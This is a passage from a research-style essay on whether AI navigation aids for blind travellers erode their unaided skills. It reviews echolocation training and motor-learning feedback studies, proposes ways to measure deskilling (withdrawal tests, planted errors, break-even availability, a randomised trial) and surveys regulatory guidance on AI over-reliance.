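| Average time in the maze | 119 s | 48 s (14th) |

The first two rows understate the progress, because people who did well had to stand further from the target. Participants never judged the discs better than chance without clicking, so they had learned to use their clicks rather than just becoming familiar with the laboratory. They also did about as well in new mazes as in those they had practised, although the new ones were mirror images of the old. Age did not clearly affect how much people improved on the two tasks with real objects, but older people tended to be slower in the mazes.

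Thaler and Norman (2021), in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization*, found that 10 weeks of this training did not change how well blind people located ordinary sounds. The skill seems quite specific, so a course in echolocation does not replace learning to judge traffic.

Three months after the course, all 12 blind participants said it had improved their mobility, and ten said it had made them more independent. One woman said she could now walk in a straight line, whereas before she had sometimes veered into the road. Another participant found the clicks less useful in noisy places. These are encouraging answers from people who had already had mobility training, but the researchers who taught the course also ran the survey, and no comparison group spent ten weeks learning something else. The researchers also did not repeat the laboratory tasks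 after three months. *Novel Stimuli to Benchmark and Train Echolocation Skills* (García-Lázaro and Teng, 2025) mentions programmes of about 6 to 60 hours and lists long-term retention as a question for further research.

García-Lázaro and Teng also looked for a way to make the first lessons easier. An echo from an object a metre away returns about 6 milliseconds after the click, and beginners have trouble telling the two apart. Ten untrained sighted people heard artificial echoes and said whether the object was to the left or right. They were correct 59 per cent of the time with the natural delay and 75 per cent when the delay was about 35 milliseconds. A teacher could start with long delays and shorten them as the student improves. The experiment did not test whether people who learn this way get better at hearing natural echoes.

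Few blind people use clicks to echolocate, and few instructors teach the skill. After six-hour workshops for professionals who work with visually impaired people, 98 per cent of those who gave feedback said they had changed their practice (Thaler, Di Gregorio and Foresteire, 2023, *6-hour Training in click-based echolocation changes practice in visual impairment professionals*). This suggests that instructors are willing to teach echolocation, but it does not show what their students learned.

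### The guidance hypothesis

Research on how people learn movements gives reason to worry about an aid that helps at every step. The guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni and colleagues published in 1984, predicts that a learner who gets feedback after every attempt will do better during practice but worse once the feedback stops. The learner corrects each error by following the feedback and so gets little practice at noticing errors by feel. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, call this switch a reversal effect.

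Schmidt and Shapiro, in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report to the US Army from the 1980s, concluded from six experiments that learners can come to rely too much on being told their results, and then fail to learn features of the task that they will need without that feedback. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared physically guiding a movement with telling people how they had done, each at two frequencies, and found support for the hypothesis that learners can become too reliant on such help. Physical guidance resembles turn-by-turn directions more closely than a score does, because it prevents errors instead of reporting them.

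A more recent experiment, *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, compared four groups who practised a balance task with feedback on none, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of their attempts. Only the 67 per cent group improved significantly, both straight after practice and in a later test. This fits the prediction that constant feedback is too much, but the groups with the least feedback did not improve significantly either. The difference between the 67 per cent group and the others may also be small, even though only that group's improvement was significant. No group did better on a second balance task.

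There are clear exceptions. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned a new way of coordinating the joints of the arm, with a sound as feedback on how they were doing. Those who heard it on every attempt later remembered the movement better without it than those who heard it on half of their attempts. *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (Wulf, Shea and Matschiner, 1998) found a similar benefit on a ski simulator. A beginner at a complicated task may not know what to correct without help, and crossing a street is closer in complexity to skiing than to moving a lever to a mark.

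The overall evidence is weaker than textbooks suggest. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list several experiments that do not show the reversal. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* pooled tests made soon after practice and tests made later, and could not confirm that the effect of feedback frequency changes between them. Students in the disc task that Norman and colleagues used heard the right answer after every attempt and still learned a good deal. Constant feedback evidently does not prevent learning, though the students might have learned more with less of it.

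### Fading, delay and help on request

If the hypothesis is right for a given skill, an aid should give less help as the learner improves, which is called fading. For example, an app teaching a blind student a route with ten turns could announce all ten on the first walk, seven on the second, three on the third and none on the fourth. The student would hear 20 announcements instead of 40 and would have to remember the turn the other 20 times. An instructor walking behind could step in after a wrong turn. Fading obstacle alerts is riskier, because without an alert the student can hit their head. Students should therefore practise without alerts only where the obstacles are soft or the instructor is close enough to prevent an accident.

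Delayed feedback lets the student make a judgement first. The student might point to where they think the door is before hearing whether they were right. Radiologists who search an image before they see the computer's marks follow the same order. Delayed feedback works for doors, shop names and compass directions, but a warning about a low branch has to come before the student reaches it.

When help is given on request, the student decides when to get it, which is useful at a kerb. It is much less certain that having this choice also improves learning. McKay (2022), in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, concludes that any such benefit is small and, on the evidence, indistinguishable from zero. St. Germain (2023), in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, found no benefit from letting people choose when to get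 feedback. In *Self-Control of Haptic Assistance for Motor Learning*, people could ask a machine to guide their movements, and most asked for little help. The practice groups did not differ significantly in later tests.

Camera apps for blind people already give help on request, and Chang and colleagues tested one, ChatGPT's live video. They recorded how people managed while using the assistant, but not what they could do afterwards without it. The trials of NOA and of the talking glasses in Indian schools did not reduce the help over time either. So these tests don't show whether gradually reducing or delaying help would leave blind users of AI aids with better skills, and the results of the movement experiments are too mixed to answer that question for these users.

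### Newly blind learners and expert travellers

An aid that helps a beginner can hinder an expert. Kolarik and colleagues had blind and blindfolded people walk around an obstacle using either sound or the Miniguide, a hand-held ultrasonic device that vibrates faster as an obstacle gets nearer. They also tested a 20-year-old blind woman who echolocated in daily life. She did as well as the others or better with sound, and about as well as them with the Miniguide, which was new to everyone. She was only one person, but the result is what one would expect if an expert has to set aside a practised skill and start again with an unfamiliar signal.

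A newly blind person has not yet learned to find a doorway by hearing. A device that finds doorways from the first day may give them the confidence to go out at all. But if it finds every doorway for them, they may never learn to do it by ear, so an instructor has good reason to turn it off for part of each lesson.

Experience with a plain cane did not predict who did well with the Tom Pouce III. One participant had used a plain cane for only about a year before training with the electronic one, and two had used one for about 40 years. But with 12 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

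Echolocation lessons may also do less for people who already travel confidently. The two blind participants who told Norman and colleagues that the course had not made them more independent said they had already been independent. One had worked with several mobility instructors over the years and felt their methods were enough. All the blind participants had been visually impaired from birth, so none had recently lost good sight. The sighted volunteers, who learned at least as well while blindfolded, are the closer comparison for people about to lose their sight. Norman and colleagues suggest that people with progressive eye disease could start learning to echolocate while they can still see.

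## How to test whether an assistant preserves skill

An instructor choosing AI glasses for a newly blind student would want to know how well earlier users travel with the glasses off. Researchers who test navigation aids rarely measure this. They usually test whether the device works and whether people can operate it.

### How researchers test aids now

*Navigation Solutions for Blind and Visually Impaired Persons* (Belli, Barsocchi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 journal papers published between 2020 and mid-2024. It graded each system on a nine-step scale of technological readiness, from basic research to a finished product proven in real conditions. Sixty per cent of the systems were on the middle steps, which cover prototypes tested in simulated or controlled settings, and 40 per cent were on the lowest ones. None reached the top three. Finished aids do exist, but the search covered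 only journal papers, and the review describes nine commercial products separately. One of these, the BuzzClip, slowed people down without reducing collisions when Pittet and colleagues tested it, so a high readiness grade would not show that a device helps.

About 39 per cent of the projects involved blind or low-vision people in the initial design. Only 44 per cent included usability tests, and some of those used blindfolded volunteers. The most common test site was a controlled indoor space, such as a room or corridor. About half of the systems required users to train before operating them, a requirement that was less common where researchers had consulted users early.

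Zandi and colleagues looked more closely at the five systems in their comparison that blind or low-vision people had definitely tested. The tests had a median of 12 participants. The longest followed 12 people through seven months of everyday use, long enough for a skill to change, but the results listed for it are collision avoidance, response time and battery life.

### What to measure, and against what

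The problems in earlier experiments suggest eight things to measure.

| What to test | Measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to experienced users | Success at tasks they already do | The same person with only their usual cane, dog or remaining sight |
| Natural cues | Share of approaching cars heard in time; error in pointing to them | The same person with the device silent, and without it |
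| Speed and safety | Time per 100 metres and collisions with the body, reported together | The same person's usual technique on an equally hard route |
| AI errors | Share of unreported hazards found and wrong messages rejected | The same hazards with the device off |
| Sudden failure | Time taken to notice, and then to continue safely | A switch-off that the person knew about |
| Unaided performance | Success with the device off, before and after months of use | A similar group without the device over the same months |
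| Continued use | Share of everyone given the device who still uses it, and why others stopped | The answers of people who kept using it |
| User control | Share of messages the user wanted; time taken to silence the device | The same device on its factory settings |

The test has to compare the device with experienced users' own technique, because beginners are slow even with a plain cane. Participants also need enough practice with the device, or the test will measure their unfamiliarity with it.

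A test of natural cues could have participants stand near a quiet road and press a button when they hear a car. The useful measure is the share of cars they hear early enough to finish crossing before the car arrives. The average warning time can hide dangerous cases. Someone who needs 8 seconds to cross might hear one car 20 seconds before it arrives and another 4 seconds before, which averages 12 seconds even though the second car leaves too little time. The test also needs stretches with no cars, since otherwise a person who pressed the button constantly would get a perfect score.

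If people hear fewer cars while the device is talking, the speech could be masking the sound of the cars or taking up the listener's attention. To test this, researchers could play the same speech backwards at the same volume. Backwards speech would mask the cars about as much but give the listener nothing to follow, so if people heard more cars with it than with normal speech, that would suggest that attention matters.

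Researchers should report speed and safety together because walking slowly can itself prevent collisions. In the corridor test by Pittet and colleagues, people using the NOA vest took about 5.6 seconds longer to walk 28 metres and had 1.3 fewer collisions with their bodies, or about four extra seconds per collision avoided. The corridor had an obstacle every seven metres. On an ordinary pavement with far fewer obstacles, the extra time per collision avoided could be much longer.

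A device that lets users choose its messages should be tested with the messages they choose, since people disagreed widely about which warnings they wanted. Too many signals can confuse people even when the device is silent, as with a vibrating belt described by Zandi and colleagues, whose testers became confused in crowds when several motors went off at once. Users may also need different settings during the day. Pivar (2026) notes in a master's thesis that blind and low-vision people's sense of independence with navigation tools changes as they move between places.

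### Planted errors and sudden failures

Drew and colleagues found that people using computer marks missed more of the targets that the software had left unmarked. A test of AI glasses should therefore include hazards that the glasses do not report and give results for them separately. The belt with several motors detected 98 per cent of obstacles in front of the user but only 67 per cent of drop-offs. On a route with nine such obstacles for every drop-off, its overall score would be 95 per cent, even though it would miss a third of the drop-offs.

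Planted errors should be rare, because people quickly learn to distrust a device that is often wrong. If the glasses fail to report one hazard in ten, each participant has to pass 50 hazards for researchers to see how they cope with five failures. Forty participants would provide 200 such observations.

Wrong messages should be measured differently, by how long the user keeps following them. A person who gives up on bad directions after 20 seconds loses little time. But when Singh and colleagues compared glasses for finding objects, one participant searched the wrong side of the room for about four minutes because the AI built into the Ray-Ban Meta glasses had sent them there.

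Assistants that depend on the internet can also fail completely. Zandi and colleagues point out that connections drop in basements, on underground transport and where mobile coverage is poor. If a device speaks only when it detects a hazard, the user can't tell whether silence means that the path is clear or that the device has crashed. A faint, regular pulse would show that it is still working, but would add another signal to notice.

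Partial failures may be even harder to detect. Zandi and colleagues describe a phone app that switches to simpler software when its server does not respond in time. The simpler software recognises only faces and the edges of stairs. A user who keeps hearing messages might not realise that the app has stopped reporting everything else, so researchers should test this state as well as a complete shutdown.

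### Calculating a change in skill

To measure deskilling, researchers have to test both groups unaided, at the start and again at the end:

skill change = (after − before in the AI group) − (after − before in the control group)

Suppose both groups succeed at 80 per cent of tasks in the first test. In the second, the AI group falls to 72 per cent and the control group to 77. The skill change is −8 − (−3), or −5 percentage points. Something other than the AI, such as roadworks or a slightly harder second test, presumably caused the control group's 3-point fall. Budzyń and colleagues had no control group, so they could not make this subtraction for the Polish endoscopists.

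The formula assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the AI, which is most plausible if access to it was randomly assigned. It can also give a negative result when nobody has lost any skill. If the AI group improves from 80 to 82 per cent and the control group from 80 to 88, the skill change is −6 points because the AI users learned less than the control group. Researchers should therefore publish all four scores.

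### Break-even availability

A loss of unaided skill matters less if the assistant is nearly always available. Let G be the gain in success when the AI is on, L the loss when it is off, and a the share of occasions on which it is available. The AI does as much good as harm when a × G = (1 − a) × L, which gives the break-even availability:

a* = L / (G + L)

A person might succeed at 80 per cent of tasks before getting the AI, 90 per cent with it, and 72 per cent without it after months of use. If the control group stays at 80 per cent, G is 10 points, L is 8 points, and a* is 8/18, or 44 per cent.

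| Availability of the AI | Overall success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 75.6% |
| 44% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 84.6% |
| 90% | 88.2% |
| 99% | 89.8% |

These figures are invented, but they show that even a substantial loss of skill can be worth accepting for a reliable assistant. The control group's result also affects a*. If it had fallen to 77 per cent, the gain would be 13 points and the loss 5, so a* would be only 28 per cent. For a task that a blind person cannot do without the AI, such as reading a printed sign, there is no skill to lose and a* is zero.

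The loss may grow with availability, because people get less practice when the assistant seldom fails. A commentary in Physicians Practice (2026) argues that doctors have less reason to keep up a skill the more reliably AI performs it. If near-constant use doubled the loss in the example to 16 points, a* would rise to 62 per cent. An assistant available 95 per cent of the time would still be well above that.

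### When failures cluster at dangerous moments

The calculation treats every occasion as equally important, so it can be badly misleading if the assistant tends to fail when mistakes are most dangerous. This could easily happen to a traveller at a busy junction, where traffic noise can drown out the assistant's voice and some people may deliberately switch it off.

Suppose a traveller faces 900 ordinary moments and 100 dangerous ones. The success rates are the same as in the example, but the AI is available in 98 per cent of ordinary moments and only 30 per cent of dangerous ones.

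| | Ordinary moments | Dangerous moments |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before getting the AI | 180 | 20 |
| Mistakes after months of use | 93.2 | 22.6 |

The AI is available 91 per cent of the time overall, more than twice the break-even level, and total mistakes fall from 200 to about 116. But mistakes at dangerous moments rise, because the AI is available for only 30 per cent of those moments, below the break-even level of 44 per cent. The traveller makes 86.8 fewer ordinary mistakes and 2.6 more dangerous ones. The AI therefore does more harm than good if a dangerous mistake is more than about 33 times as bad as an ordinary one, and stepping in front of a car is far more than 33 times as bad as walking past a shop.

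Researchers should therefore calculate a* separately for each task and for dangerous conditions. For unexpected breakdowns, the unaided score from the sudden-failure test gives a more realistic L, because a person who knows the glasses are off will probably do better than one whose glasses have just failed in the middle of a crossing.

### A trial of AI glasses

A workable trial could recruit blind and low-vision adults who already travel alone and have had mobility training. It would randomly assign them to receive the glasses either immediately or six months later, with the waiting group serving as the control. Everyone would keep using their usual cane or guide dog.

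The number of participants depends on how much people's unaided scores vary from one test to the next. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true loss of 5 points:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 5² ≈ 63

If a fifth of the participants drop out, the trial needs 79 in each group, or about 160 in total. That is large for this field, and several rehabilitation centres would have to share the work. A trial with 12 people, the median size that Zandi and colleagues found, would have the same chance of detecting a loss only if the loss were about 16 points or more. A pilot study should come first, because the standard deviation is a guess. Another 80 people could receive the glasses and practise without them once a week, to test whether practice prevents a loss.

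Both groups would take unaided tests at the start, after three months and after six months. Each test would use new routes of equal difficulty. Nobody wears glasses in an unaided test, so assessors could score videos without knowing which group a person belongs to. At six months, the glasses group would take the unaided test before the tests with planted errors, because those errors might make participants more careful in the unaided test.

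A second unaided test two weeks later could help explain any loss. During those weeks, people in the glasses group would switch off the travel functions but could still use the glasses to read. A quick recovery in their scores would suggest that they had been making less effort or had picked up a bad habit, although two weeks of unaided travel would also give them practice.

The glasses should record how long people use them, because light use, as in the earlier trial of GPS glasses, reveals little. Five hours a week would add up to 130 hours in six months. Even this much use would not show what happens after five years, and the comparison with the waiting group ends when that group receives its glasses. Annual tests could still detect a slow decline, but age or worsening hearing might be the cause.

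Researchers should never plant an error at a live crossing. Participants could stand back from the kerb and press a button when they would start to cross. Obstacle tests could use soft foam on a closed course, with an instructor within arm's reach. Participants would consent beforehand to the risk that the glasses might give wrong messages or stop working. An independent committee would track accidents in daily life and stop the trial if the glasses group had clearly more injuries per trip. Counting injuries per person would overstate the risk of the glasses if they encouraged people to go out more.

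People who stop using the glasses should stay in the trial, since they can still take an unaided test. The main analysis would keep them in the group they were randomly assigned to. Leaving them out could hide a harm if people quit because the glasses made travel harder.

Some participants will refuse further tests, and the researchers should show how much the missing scores could change the result. Suppose 64 of the 80 people in the glasses group take the final test and have lost 4 points on average compared with the control group. If the 16 missing people lost nothing, the average loss for the whole group is 3.2 points. If they lost 10 points each, it is 5.2.

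### Which skills are worth keeping

A real loss of skill may still be acceptable. In the Newsweek article *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

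Chehade's example shows that a backup skill can become unnecessary, but only once the technology can handle its own failures. Until then, patients with complications needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. He says only that "many" complications can now be handled with the newer technology, and he gives no figures. AI glasses that miss drop-offs or lose their connection underground cannot yet handle their own failures.

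Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, no longer knows how to read a map and does not mind. But he says in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, that doctors need to stay sharp because AI is not always available. He also warns that avoiding AI would leave patients with the shortcomings of present-day care.

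The case for preserving a skill is strongest when people would need it immediately if the assistant failed. A traveller who cannot hear an approaching car has no time to look for help, whereas one who has forgotten the way to a café can usually stop and ask. People also need some skills to check the assistant. A review by Natali (2025) identifies physical examination, diagnosis and clinical judgement among the medical skills most vulnerable to AI, and a doctor would use all three to notice that an AI was wrong. Skills that took years to learn also deserve more caution than those a person could relearn in an afternoon.

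Many people may prefer ease to practice. The neuroscientist Adam Green, also quoted by AAMC, doubts that people will choose the harder way of thinking when AI lets them avoid it, and he wants institutions to reward the effort. A hospital can do that and has good reason to, because its patients bear much of the risk when a doctor's skill declines. But a blind adult travelling alone bears most of the risk personally. It would be hard to justify making blind people practise finding doorways by ear when nobody makes sighted drivers practise reading maps.

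But they can only make an informed choice if they know what they might lose. The information scientist Kevin Crowston, quoted by Lenharo, hopes that awareness of deskilling will prompt people to think about which skills they want to maintain and which they are willing to hand over. Results from a withdrawal test would give them evidence for that decision. Designers could also make practice less tedious. Wachter suggests AI tools that sometimes test or coach their users. For example, glasses could let users who want practice point to a door before hearing where it is, though never while they are waiting to cross a road.

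### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Aviation has the most direct guidance. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) expects a company seeking approval for an AI system to assess the risk of deskilling. The company should provide training and practice to preserve the skills, then evaluate people at the end of the training to check that they are still proficient. Tests should also confirm that users can oversee the system.

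This is close to a withdrawal test but weaker in two ways. A pilot could decline from excellent to adequate and still pass, because EASA asks for an adequate level, not a comparison with earlier performance. An evaluation straight after training may also miss skills that fade between courses. Regular checks help with the second problem, and Wachter points to the simulator tests that airline pilots must pass every six months.

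The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA (2026) told a conference in September that it had proposed a third version of the paper, as well as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA also advised other aviation authorities to ask whether people can realistically do what is expected of them when operations are abnormal. The same question would suit a test of AI glasses, whose maker may expect the user to take over instantly at a noisy junction.

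American medicine relies more on advice. AAMC's *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* sets out what students and doctors should learn to use AI safely, and AHRQ, a US government health agency, offers hospitals guidance on working with AI. Some hospitals set stricter rules. The Brooklyn Hospital Center requires staff to be able to do a task without AI before they use an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This helps ensure that staff learn the skill in the first place, but a check before adoption cannot detect a later decline. If applied to blind people, the same rule would forbid some of an AI assistant's most useful functions, such as reading print aloud.

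Makers of navigation aids seem to face less scrutiny. None of the studies Zandi and colleagues reviewed specified what a device is guaranteed to do when it fails, although a missed hazard could injure someone, and none reported how its design met laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act or the European Accessibility Act. Those laws mainly protect disabled people's access to products and services, so complying with them would not show that users keep their skills. Before buying glasses for its clients, a rehabilitation agency could ask the maker for withdrawal-test results. It could also collect some itself, because its instructors already watch people travel without a device.
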